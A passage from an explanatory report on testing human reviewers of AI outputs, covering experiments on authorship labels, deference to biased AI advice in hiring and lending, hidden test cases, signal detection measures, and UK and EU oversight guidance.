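The experiments used different tasks. Queneau's readers saw both labels side by side and had to choose, which encourages people to compare the authors as well as the texts. Todasco and Cesare's readers saw one label above one story and may hardly have noticed it. Of the 300 people recruited, 43 could not name the story's stated author afterwards, although 42 of those 43 correctly answered a question about the plot.

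The researchers excluded readers who had forgotten the label, as planned. The remaining readers all recalled it, but the exclusions may have undermined the random assignment. For one of the two stories, 27% of readers failed the question about the label when it said a human wrote the story, compared with 12% in the other conditions. People who forget a label may differ from those who remember it, so an attention check about the label can make the groups less comparable.

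The largest difference is probably statistical power, a study's chance of detecting an effect that exists. Todasco and Cesare analysed 254 people and say they could reliably detect only medium-sized effects. Their figures give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.24 to 0.64 points for the gap between the human and AI labels. That range includes zero, but also penalties for AI larger than the 0.20 points they observed.

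Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) first reported, in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, that revealing AI authorship had no meaningful effect on how people judged creative writing. The same three researchers then ran 16 experiments and reached the opposite conclusion in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Across about 27,000 people, an AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

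In Todasco and Cesare's study, a 6.2% drop would be about 0.29 points. With 77 readers in the human-label group and 83 in the AI-label group, the study had roughly a one in four chance of detecting a drop that size. It would have needed about 370 readers in each group for an 80% chance. Its result therefore does not contradict the larger experiments.

Weak AI writing doesn't fully explain the penalty. The *Online Appendix* to the larger project describes an experiment in which 1,572 people read prize-winning human stories from 2018 to 2022. Readers who believed an AI had written the story rated it 0.39 points lower than readers who believed a person had. The penalty was the same when the label described a person using AI.

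An average can also hide differences between people. Todasco and Cesare found that people who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written than one labelled as human-written, while people who liked AI showed no such difference. An organisation that finds no average effect of a label among its reviewers could still have a few who react strongly to it.

### Labels and the search for errors

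*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) covers a task closer to checking AI than judging fiction is. In the study, 505 people rated the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice merely because it is traditional. Participants saw one of four authorship labels or none, and the analysis included only people who had passed the attention checks.

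| Label | Average logic rating of fallacious comments (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, with an average of 3.84. The human label therefore made people worse at telling bad arguments from good ones, rather than more generous in general. Confident wording had a similar effect in Hosking's experiment. People in the two groups whose labels named a mainly human author also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they examined the comments less closely.

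It is surprising that labelling a comment as human-written raised its ratings by almost a full point, because people would normally assume that a person wrote an unlabelled comment under a news story. The label may have reassured participants who had begun to suspect AI, but the study did not test this, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size. The findings on mixed authorship also conflict. These participants treated a human with AI assistance like a human, whereas fiction readers in Raj and colleagues' experiments penalised that combination as much as AI alone.

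### Changing only one feature

The cues differ in how cleanly a tester can vary them. From cleanest to least clean, they are:

| Cue | What else tends to change | A cleaner version |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship label | Nothing in the text, but one name may carry more prestige | Plain labels such as "written by a person" and "written by an AI" |
| Confident wording | Length, refusals and the number of factual claims | Edit only words such as "probably" and keep every claim |
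| Length | Coverage, detail and possibly accuracy | Add sentences that independent readers agree contribute nothing |

Authorship labels are the easiest of the three cues to isolate, but they are the least relevant to many raters, who know that an AI wrote both answers they are comparing. Labels matter more when reviewers compare a model's work with a professional's, or check material with a disclosure label.

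Even careful edits to tone can change a sentence's meaning, because a hedge signals how certain the claim is. If the deadline is really 60 days, a rater has good reason to prefer "The deadline is probably 30 days" to "The deadline is 30 days." The tester should therefore ask raters whether the claim is true, as Hosking and colleagues did, as well as which version is better.

Adding empty sentences to an answer isolates the effect of length better than asking a model for a longer answer, but it tests only how reviewers react to padding. Reviewers may mark down padding they notice and still give too much credit to long answers that look substantial.

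When a side effect is unavoidable, its direction affects whether it could explain the result. In Hosking's experiment, the cautious answers had fewer factual errors, which should have led raters to report fewer. Raters reported more, so the change in accuracy cannot explain the result. In the lawyers' length test, any content the longer answers gained would have helped them, so it could explain part of the result. A tester can use this by adding both padding and a factual error to one answer in a pair. If reviewers then choose that answer more often than before, better content cannot be the reason.

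## Do reviewers correct a biased AI recommendation or add bias of their own?

A loan officer who sees an AI's advice may reject more Black applicants than white ones because the officer is biased, because the model is biased, or because the officer trusts the model mainly when it recommends rejecting a Black applicant. The final decisions don't show which of these is the reason.

Biased recommendations are a practical problem. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4 million job applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the outcomes had an adverse impact on their group under US employment discrimination standards.

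### Varying the name and the advice separately

To separate the possible causes, a tester varies the name on the file and the AI's recommendation independently. Each name appears equally often with advice to approve, with advice to reject and with no advice at all. Suppose a bank's reviewers approve the same set of files at these rates:

| | No AI | AI recommends approval | AI recommends rejection |
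|---|---|---|---|
| **White-sounding name** | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| **Black-sounding name** | 52% | 62% | 32% |

The reviewers' own bias appears in the first column, where no advice can influence them. It is 8 percentage points.

The difference between the other two columns measures the influence of the advice, and it is 30 points for both names. Each file received its advice at random, so the influence can't come from the advice reflecting something real about the file. A large difference suggests that reviewers defer to the AI, although it may be sensible to give some weight to a model that is usually right.

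Selective deference means following advice more readily when it favours one group. Here, advice to approve raises the approval rate by 20 points for white names but only 10 for Black names. Advice to reject lowers it by 10 points for white names and 20 for Black names. A tester without the no-AI group would miss this, because the gap between the names is 18 points under either recommendation. The reviewers would seem to have an 18-point bias and to follow the advice equally for both groups.

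The same figures predict what would happen with a biased model. If it recommended approving 70% of the files under white names and 50% of the same files under Black names, the reviewers would approve 71% and 47%. That 24-point gap has three parts:

- 8 points come from the reviewers' unaided bias.
- 10 points come from selective deference.
- 6 points come from the model's bias, because a 20-point difference in advice has 30% of its full effect.

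If a model recommended approving 60% of the files under both names, there would still be an 18-point gap, larger than the gap the reviewers produced alone.

A control group that gets no AI advice also keeps a tester from blaming the advice for mistakes reviewers would have made anyway. In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, bad advice influenced recruiters' choices among CVs, but 35.8% of the control group chose the least suitable CV without any advice. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends adding groups of reviewers who see the AI's prediction either with or without its reasons, and checking whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups of applicants.

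### Professionals who rarely followed the AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested how HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany used AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), describe three stages:

1. The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. In the hiring task, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the lending task, they received 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how many to give back to the lender.
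2. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. The generic AI strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.
3. Each of 1,411 professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of these reviewers, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one.

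The reviewers earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well. Reviewers with an AI saw each applicant's overall grade and a grade for each characteristic the AI used. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, reviewers chose the woman over an otherwise comparable man about 54% of the time. They chose the Italian over an otherwise comparable German about 47% of the time overall, which was not significantly different from 50%. The regression results in the longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), imply that German reviewers chose the Italian about 44% of the time and Italian reviewers about 51%.

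The EU Policy Lab's summary of the experiment, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), correctly reports that reviewers were "just as likely" to follow either AI, but they didn't follow either one very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the reviewers showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an AI's advice, rather than deference.

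Ignoring the advice cost them money:

| Applicants | Hiring: average correct sums | Lending: average points repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Chosen with the fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Chosen with the generic AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Recommended by the fair AI | 61.2 | 114.9 |
| Recommended by the generic AI | 64.8 | 119.8 |

The reviewers did about as well as if they had chosen at random. But the comparison probably overstates how well the AI performs, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants that the reviewers chose from and kept no separate data for testing.

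Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI. The conference paper reports that it turned into a preference for men with the generic AI, but the longer report describes a clear reversal only among male reviewers. Reviewers with the generic AI also chose fewer Italians. The drop was larger among Italian reviewers, who had shown no bias against Italians on their own. In this experiment, human review did not cancel out the AI's bias.

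### Why the fair AI reduced only one bias

The fair AI did not grade gender or nationality. It gave reviewers other reasons for choosing someone, but no warning that they were giving too much weight to nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues explain that it countered an existing preference for women, whereas reviewers overall had no significant nationality bias for it to reduce. This explains the average result, but not why German reviewers remained biased against Italians with the fair AI.

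The reviewers' stated preferences may explain why the two biases changed differently. Before choosing, they rated gender as the least important characteristic and split almost evenly between preferring men and preferring women. They rated nationality as more important, and their preferences closely followed their own nationality (a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.34 for gender). Reviewers may have set aside a slight preference for women once they had grades for income, education and interviews to consider, but kept a stronger preference for compatriots. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and both biases were small enough that chance could account for some of the difference in how they changed.

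There is less evidence of selective deference. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that reviewers followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their own preferences. But they found that personal preferences affected choices about equally with and without AI, which suggests that reviewers may simply have chosen what they already preferred.

Suppose a reviewer chooses the German 56% of the time without advice, and any recommendation shifts the choice 5 points toward the recommended candidate. The reviewer will then choose the German 61% of the time when the AI recommends the German, and the Italian 49% when it recommends the Italian. The AI seems more persuasive when it agrees with the reviewer, but its effect is 5 points in both cases.

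Telling reviewers that the generic AI discriminated did not make them noticeably more critical of it. They rated it about as fair and accurate as other reviewers rated the fair AI.

### Choices that followed the AI up to 90% of the time

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found a much stronger influence. They recruited people in the United States through an online research platform to choose candidates for interviews, and analysed 1,526 screening scenarios from 528 of them. The jobs ranged from nurse practitioner and sales engineer to housekeeper and usher.

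Each scenario had five résumés, all from men. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four had similar qualifications, and their names and membership of student and cultural groups indicated their race. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates, and the researchers excluded scenarios in which a participant chose the unqualified one. In the remaining scenarios, participants had to choose either two white candidates and one from the other group, or one white candidate and two from the other group.

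The researchers simulated the AI's advice so that they could control its bias. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. Moderately biased advice favoured white candidates at rates the researchers had measured in three language models, or favoured the other group at the same rates. Severely biased advice always recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often participants chose more white candidates:

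| AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Always favours white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Always favours the other group | 9% | 14% |

With no advice or neutral advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. The gap between 41% and 54% for low-status jobs could be due to chance. With biased advice, participants followed the AI whichever race it favored. A fixed prejudice for or against white candidates can't explain both the 90% and the 9%.

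These figures don't show that participants would have followed the AI against clear evidence. The four candidates were about equally good, so someone short of time could use the recommendation as a tie-breaker without choosing a worse candidate. The tie-breaker would still be unfair, and its effects would add up if many employers used the same biased system. To measure deference more directly, a study would need to have the AI sometimes recommend a visibly weaker candidate.

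Even participants who said the AI's advice was unimportant were influenced by it. When severely biased advice matched common stereotypes, recommending white candidates for high-status jobs and the other group for low-status ones, these participants' choices differed from the no-AI condition by only about 4 points on average. When the advice reversed the stereotypes, their choices differed by about 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people find the familiar bias easier to spot. This pattern could be a form of selective deference, but the result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs a separate test.

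### Did an implicit association test help?

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories. Someone who sorts faster when white identities and high status share a response key, for example, is thought to associate the two.

Taking the test first was associated with a 13.0% increase in preference for Black candidates for high-status jobs and a 12.7% increase for Hispanic candidates. For Asian candidates, the main change was a 12.6% decrease in preference for low-status jobs. All three changes went against stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that such tests could make reviewers more resistant to biased AI.

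The evidence for that is thin. Task order significantly changed how job status affected participants' choices (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was significant, including the 13% one. The researchers also report no significant interaction between task order and the AI's advice. Taking the test first may have made choices less stereotyped in general without making participants less likely to follow the AI. Their test scores did not help predict their choices.

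### Why the two experiments disagree

The Commission's reviewers followed even strong advice only about 55% of the time, while Wilson's participants followed severely biased advice up to about 90% of the time. The tasks differed in several ways that could explain this:

| | Gaudeul and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | HR and banking professionals | General online participants |
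| Payment | Depended on the chosen applicant's performance | Fixed |
| Candidates | Often differed in age, income, education or interview score | Four with similar qualifications |
| Time limit for choosing | None described | Four minutes for five résumés |
| Information about the AI | What it valued and whether it used gender and nationality | No warning that it might be biased |

People may rely on advice more when the candidates are hard to tell apart. That would fit earlier research, cited by Wilson's team, which found less over-reliance on easy tasks. Testing whether this explains the gap would require an experiment that varied only the difference in quality between candidates.

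Neither experiment fully isolated the effect of the applicant's identity. In the Commission's study, the researchers chose pairs of real applicants who usually differed in either gender or nationality, but who could also differ in age, education, income and interview score. They used regression to adjust for these differences. Such an adjustment is safer here than with ordinary hiring records, because the reviewers saw only six characteristics and the regression included all of them. But the regression assumed that each step up in age had the same effect, although most reviewers said they preferred the middle age group.

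The advice in that study also depended on the applicants' characteristics. The comparison between the three groups of reviewers is more reliable because the researchers decided which AI each group saw.

Wilson's team controlled the advice, but the scenario without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could partly explain any difference between it and the later ones. This doesn't affect the comparison between advice favouring white candidates and advice favouring the other group, where the effect was largest. The neutral and moderate results are less certain because the researchers had to discard 429 scenarios after finding that the AI had recommended candidates at the wrong rates.

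Both studies used online tasks with no real jobs or loans at stake, although the Commission's applicants received small payments if reviewers chose them. Recruiters might check the AI's advice more carefully if they have to work with the person they hire or answer for the decision, and less carefully if they have hundreds of files to get through.

### Could participants be hiding their bias?

People who know they are in an experiment may show less bias than usual, especially when race or gender is easy to notice. The Commission's researchers asked reviewers which gender and nationality they preferred, and showed them their answers before they chose. Wilson's participants compared candidates from different racial groups side by side, with résumés that named groups such as a Black student union. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about bias, but some may have guessed.

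If participants hide their bias when they decide alone, they will look fairer in the no-AI condition than they are. They may also feel freer to favour one group when an AI recommends it, because they can attribute the choice to the AI. The experiment would then count some of the reviewers' own bias as an effect of the AI.

Without AI, Wilson's participants chose evenly between groups, but Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap among employers who didn't know they were in a study. Attitudes may have improved since then, or Wilson's participants may have been more careful because they knew someone was watching. Wilson's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

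*Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias* reports the same problem in a German experiment. Participants without AI often chose candidates of foreign origin, although earlier research has found strong discrimination in Germany, particularly against Turkish applicants. Participants who received AI recommendations tended to choose fewer of these candidates, and recommending a foreign candidate made that candidate less likely to be chosen. The researchers suggest algorithm aversion as the cause. If the effect is specific to foreign candidates, it would be an unusual form of selective deference, in which favourable advice works against one group.

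In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) gave 260 people biased or unbiased hiring advice from an AI. About 60% of participants did not notice the bias, but according to Wilson and colleagues, those who did relied less on the advice. A tester should therefore ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about and whether the advice seemed biased. These are separate questions, because someone can suspect that the study is about race without noticing whom the AI favours.

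### Recruiters doing their normal work

Recruiters filling real vacancies have less reason to behave well for a researcher. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, an AI suggested 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the suggestions before searching the database themselves, or skip them and only search.

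The researchers measured gender balance by dividing the selection rate for available women by the rate for available men. A ratio of 1 means women and men were selected at the same rate. At 0.80, recruiters would contact 80 women for every 100 men if the database held equal numbers of each.

| Candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| AI's top suggestions, if contacted automatically | 0.699 |
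| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the suggestions | 0.854 |
| – from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – from the recruiter's own search afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters appeared to correct much of the AI's imbalance and to do better with its suggestions than without them. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest lists. But recruiters chose for each vacancy whether to look at the suggestions, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so the vacancies where they looked may have differed from the start from those where they didn't.

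The AI's own suggestions offer a rough check, because the same model produced them for every vacancy. The ratio for the AI's top suggestions was 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters looked at the list and 0.699 overall, which implies about 0.68 for the rest. The AI's suggestions were therefore also more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters looked at them, by about 0.03, which is most of the 0.041 difference between recruiters who looked at the suggestions and those who skipped them. (The paper gives this difference as 0.063 in one place, but that figure matches the gap for later searches.) The apparent benefit of combining people and AI may therefore come mostly from differences between vacancies.

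There is better evidence that recruiters corrected the AI's list itself. The ratio rose from 0.710 among the AI's top suggestions to 0.791 among the people recruiters contacted from its list. Both figures cover the same vacancies, so differences between vacancies can't explain the rise. The reason for it is less clear, because Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender. Recruiters may have guessed gender from a career history, or they may have judged some women's experience better than the AI did. The study didn't vary a gender cue, so it can't measure how recruiters respond to one.

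A ratio below 1 doesn't prove bias either, because the main analysis compared the people contacted with everyone in the database, including people with no relevant qualifications. A separate analysis compared people within the same job category, and women were still under-represented in about 85% of the 87 categories. In childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, the ratio was 0.73. Men and women in a category may still differ in experience, but the result makes it harder to attribute the whole imbalance to male-dominated occupations.

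*Better Together* (2025) avoids the problem of recruiters choosing when to use AI. It describes a field experiment with 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, who had all completed an AI interview. Recruiters saw the AI's report for only a randomly chosen group of applicants. The hiring managers who later interviewed the shortlisted candidates did not see the report or know which group a candidate was in.

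This design can show how the report changes hiring. But each recruiter saw applicants from only one experimental group, so with few recruiters, one recruiter's unusual strictness could be mistaken for an effect of the report. To find selective deference, researchers would also need to check whether the report changed the chances of men and women, or of different ethnic groups, by different amounts.

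Field evidence also suggests that not every override is a correction. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who seemed to make more exceptions to hiring recommendations got worse hires on average. Those managers may have had poorer judgement, or they may have made exceptions because they had few good applicants.

Reviewers can correct only the recommendations they see. Bommasani and colleagues found that applicants would need to apply widely to make sure a person considered their applications at all, because the algorithms screened out so many first. If an employer tests its reviewers only on applicants who pass that screening, it may find that the reviewers treat everyone fairly even if the algorithm has already rejected too many people from one group.

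## Can an organisation test its reviewers during ordinary work?

The people in the hiring experiments knew they were in a study, and some may have chosen more carefully because of it. An organisation can reduce this problem by hiding test cases among its reviewers' ordinary work. It can still tell reviewers that it runs tests, as long as it doesn't reveal which cases they are.

The hidden cases can be planted items or covert pairs. A planted item is a case with a known correct answer, such as a loan that the system recommends approving because it misread a yearly bonus as monthly income. A covert pair is a paired test whose two versions arrive separately, as if they were unrelated work.

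| | Planted item | Covert pair |
|---|---|---|
| **What the tester controls** | Whether the AI's output is faulty | A cue, such as the applicant's name |
| **Reference answer** | Needed | Not needed |
| **What it measures** | How well the reviewer detects faults | How much the cue changes decisions |
| **What it can miss** | Bias in cases with no clear right answer | Mistakes the reviewer makes on both versions |

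Each kind of test can miss faults that the other catches, so an organisation that worries about both bias and missed errors needs both.

### Getting test cases into the queue

Closed files are a good source of realistic cases. The tester replaces names, addresses and account numbers, and changes enough other details that nobody could recognise the applicant. The tester then plants a fault by altering the file so that the AI's recommendation is clearly wrong under the organisation's written policy. Two experienced people who aren't being tested should each confirm that the fault is there and that a reviewer could find it from the file.

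The tester also needs invented files with sound recommendations. Without them, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score, and anyone who learned to recognise an invented file would know to reject it. To check realism, the tester can mix 20 invented files with 20 real ones and ask a colleague to sort them. If the colleague does much better than chance, some detail is revealing which files are invented, perhaps a reference number out of sequence or an unusually tidy bank statement.

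Planted items can arrive at random times. The two versions of a pair should arrive weeks apart and in random order, as in any paired test. Colleagues in an office may also compare notes, so the tester shouldn't send the same unusual café to everyone in one week.

Test decisions must not affect real people. For loan files, the tester could take these precautions:

1. Give each test file a marker that the software can read but the reviewer can't see.
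2. Have the software record the decision and then stop, before it sends a letter, releases money or reports anything to a credit bureau.
3. Use account numbers that cannot receive money, in case the software misses the marker.
4. Give the invented applicant a phone number and email address that the test team answers, since a careful reviewer may want to check something.
5. Leave test decisions out of approval statistics and out of any data used to retrain the model.

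The same precautions apply to other reviewers. Developers should keep raters' labels on test items out of the reward model's training data, and a planted payment from a software agent should go to a dummy account. Nobody should alter a real applicant's file for a test, because the applicant could be denied a loan if the file isn't restored correctly.

The log should record the version, the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and reasons, and the time taken for every test item. Reviewers can learn the result of a planted item as soon as they have decided, while they still remember the file. With a pair, the tester has to wait until the reviewer has judged both versions, and preferably until the round of tests is over, because an early explanation would reveal the cue.

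A reviewer who misses a fault hasn't necessarily deferred to the AI, so some reviewers should get the same file without the AI's recommendation, like the no-AI groups in the hiring experiments.

### Measuring detection separately from strictness

The share of faults a reviewer catches is a poor measure on its own, because anyone can raise it by rejecting more. Suppose two reviewers judge the same planted items:

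| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty outputs rejected** | 60% | 85% |
| **Sound outputs rejected** | 10% | 35% |

Signal detection theory treats a reviewer's ability to tell faulty outputs from good ones as separate from their readiness to reject. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as noticing a faint sound, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. In the standard model, each output seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who rejects it if the suspicion passes some threshold. Faulty outputs seem more suspicious on average, but some good outputs seem more suspicious than some faulty ones.

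Let H be the share of faulty outputs the reviewer rejects and F the share of sound ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formulas for sensitivity, d′, and threshold, c:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For the lenient reviewer, 60% becomes 0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28, so sensitivity is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 and the threshold is 0.51. The strict reviewer has a sensitivity of 1.42 and a threshold of −0.33. A threshold of zero lies midway between the average faulty output and the average sound one. The two reviewers can tell faulty outputs from sound ones about equally well, but the strict one needs less evidence to reject.

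On a test with equal numbers of faulty and sound outputs, both reviewers would be right 75% of the time, but their results in ordinary work would be very different. If 50 of every 1,000 outputs were faulty, the lenient reviewer would catch 30 faults and wrongly reject 95 sound outputs. The strict reviewer would catch about 42 faults and wrongly reject about 332 sound outputs. Someone who approved everything would catch no faults but would be right 95% of the time, more often than either reviewer.

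Each extra fault the strict reviewer catches comes with about 19 more wrongful rejections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives a formula for the best threshold, which rises as faults become rarer and falls as missing one becomes more harmful. With 5% of outputs faulty, the lenient reviewer's threshold is about right if a missed fault does nine times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, and the strict reviewer's is about right if it does 30 times as much. If a manager only tells reviewers to "be careful", each of them has to guess which mistake matters more.

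The same figures could describe a single reviewer. Suppose every output is a recommendation to approve a loan, and the reviewer is lenient when the applicant's name sounds white and strict when it sounds Black. The reviewer spots faults about equally well under both names, but needs less evidence to turn a Black applicant down. A tester who used only faulty files would see the reviewer reject 85% of them under Black-sounding names and 60% under white-sounding names, and might conclude that the reviewer was checking Black applicants' files better.

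An AI tool's design can also change the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared two kinds of decision support and found that people could perform equally well with both while requiring different amounts of evidence. Subject expertise did not prevent this shift. An organisation that changes its review software should therefore repeat the tests even if overall accuracy stays the same.

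If a reviewer catches all ten planted faults, H is 100% and Φ⁻¹(H) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a success to the count and one to the total, which gives 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The meaning of the threshold's sign depends on what the researcher asks people to detect. A negative threshold means a tendency to accept advice in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), where the task is to recognise correct advice, but a tendency to reject in the loan example, where the task is to recognise faults.

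### Airports, forensic laboratories and rare faults

Airport security uses planted items in a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons and other threats into the X-ray images that screeners examine. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the false threats appear at unpredictable intervals and that the software immediately shows screeners what they caught or missed. EDPS suggests similar "awareness checkpoints" for people who oversee automated decisions, including simulated anomalies and short questions about the state of the system.

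The comparison with airport screening has limits. A screener looks at a bag for seconds, the threat is either in the picture or not, and the software can reveal that it was a test before anyone opens the bag. A loan file takes much longer to review, and the fault may lie in its reasoning rather than in any one figure. Airport practice shows that hidden tests can be part of routine work, but not how much they would improve loan decisions.

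Forensic laboratories are closer to this kind of work. Most of their proficiency tests are open, so analysts know they are being tested and can take extra care. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, quality staff instead prepare mock cases with known answers and submit them as ordinary casework. In 2020, Callan Hundl and colleagues reported that analysts completed 901 of these cases between 2015 and 2018 and recognised only 51, or about 6%, as tests. Skilled people can therefore fail to notice most realistic tests, though preparing these cases required staff who knew each type of evidence.

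Planted items may also counteract people's tendency to miss a larger share of faults when good AI makes them rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Later experiments suggested that the main cause was a shift in the threshold rather than a loss of sensitivity, meaning that people became more ready to say that nothing was there.

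Planting faulty outputs may make reviewers more alert, because they meet faults more often. If one real output in 100 is faulty and the tester adds five faulty ones, reviewers meet six faults in 105 outputs, almost six times the old rate. Greater alertness is useful if the aim is to keep reviewers attentive, but it also makes the results overstate how well they did before the tests began. A tester who wants to know how reviewers normally perform should plant few faults and accept that it will take longer to collect enough of them.

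### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that resemble a planted-item test with an unusually high rate of faults. Participants judged AI answers that were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each question had two possible answers. Few participants could rely on what they already knew, because the questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

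In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. GPT-3.5's original answers were right on three of the four. Participants guessed first, questioned the model in a chat, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all the model's original answers.

Each participant had one question on which the original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) answered that question correctly. Combined with the overall accuracy, this implies that when the model's answer was right, participants failed to choose it about 18% of the time. Treating those two percentages as H and F gives a sensitivity of only about 0.6 and a threshold of about 0.6. Even this slightly overstates their sensitivity, because in 20 of the 72 successes the model itself gave the right answer during the chat and did not change it.

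Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. That result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference.

The second experiment gave people a better chance to check the AI's answers. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, each of whom judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and gave new probabilities. They then searched online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave final probabilities. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. A separate group of ten people did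 the research without seeing any AI answer.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Saw the AI's answer | 74% |
| Saw the AI's answer and its research questions | 73% |
| Searched online without AI | 73% |
| Accepting every AI answer | 75% |

People who saw the AI's answer became more confident in it after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. This was true even of those who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. A participant who found that one claim in the AI's argument was true may have taken this as support for the whole answer.

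Another possible explanation is that questions that mislead a model also mislead someone searching the web, because the evidence that is easy to find supports the wrong answer. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to compare how people with and without the AI's answer did on the questions it got wrong. The group without AI had only ten members, and their scores varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%.

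The models in both experiments are now old, and reviewers of current systems face fewer and subtler mistakes. But the results still show the risk of relying on logs of time spent and documents opened. A reviewer could spend 20 minutes on a file and open a dozen documents while becoming surer of a wrong answer. Overall scores are no more revealing, since people who checked for 20 minutes did about as well as someone who checked nothing. A tester therefore has to report results for faulty and sound outputs separately.

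### What UK and EU rules ask for

Regulators want proof that human review is real, but they give little guidance on how to test it. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulated data protection until 30 September 2026, when the new Information Commission took over its functions, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), a notice from the culture department. ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit for AI, expects organisations to:

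- write a test plan that sets the sample size, the target accuracy and the acceptable rate of error
- keep a log of when reviewers override the AI and why
- give reviewers manageable caseloads and enough time
- have a way to redo decisions, for example if there is "one rogue human reviewer"

The toolkit also lists "mystery shopping", in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". Read literally, this means the tester waits until a reviewer disagrees and then supplies misleading information, perhaps to see whether the reviewer holds firm. The ICO more likely meant something like a planted item, in which misleading information makes the AI's output wrong and the tester checks whether the reviewer disagrees.

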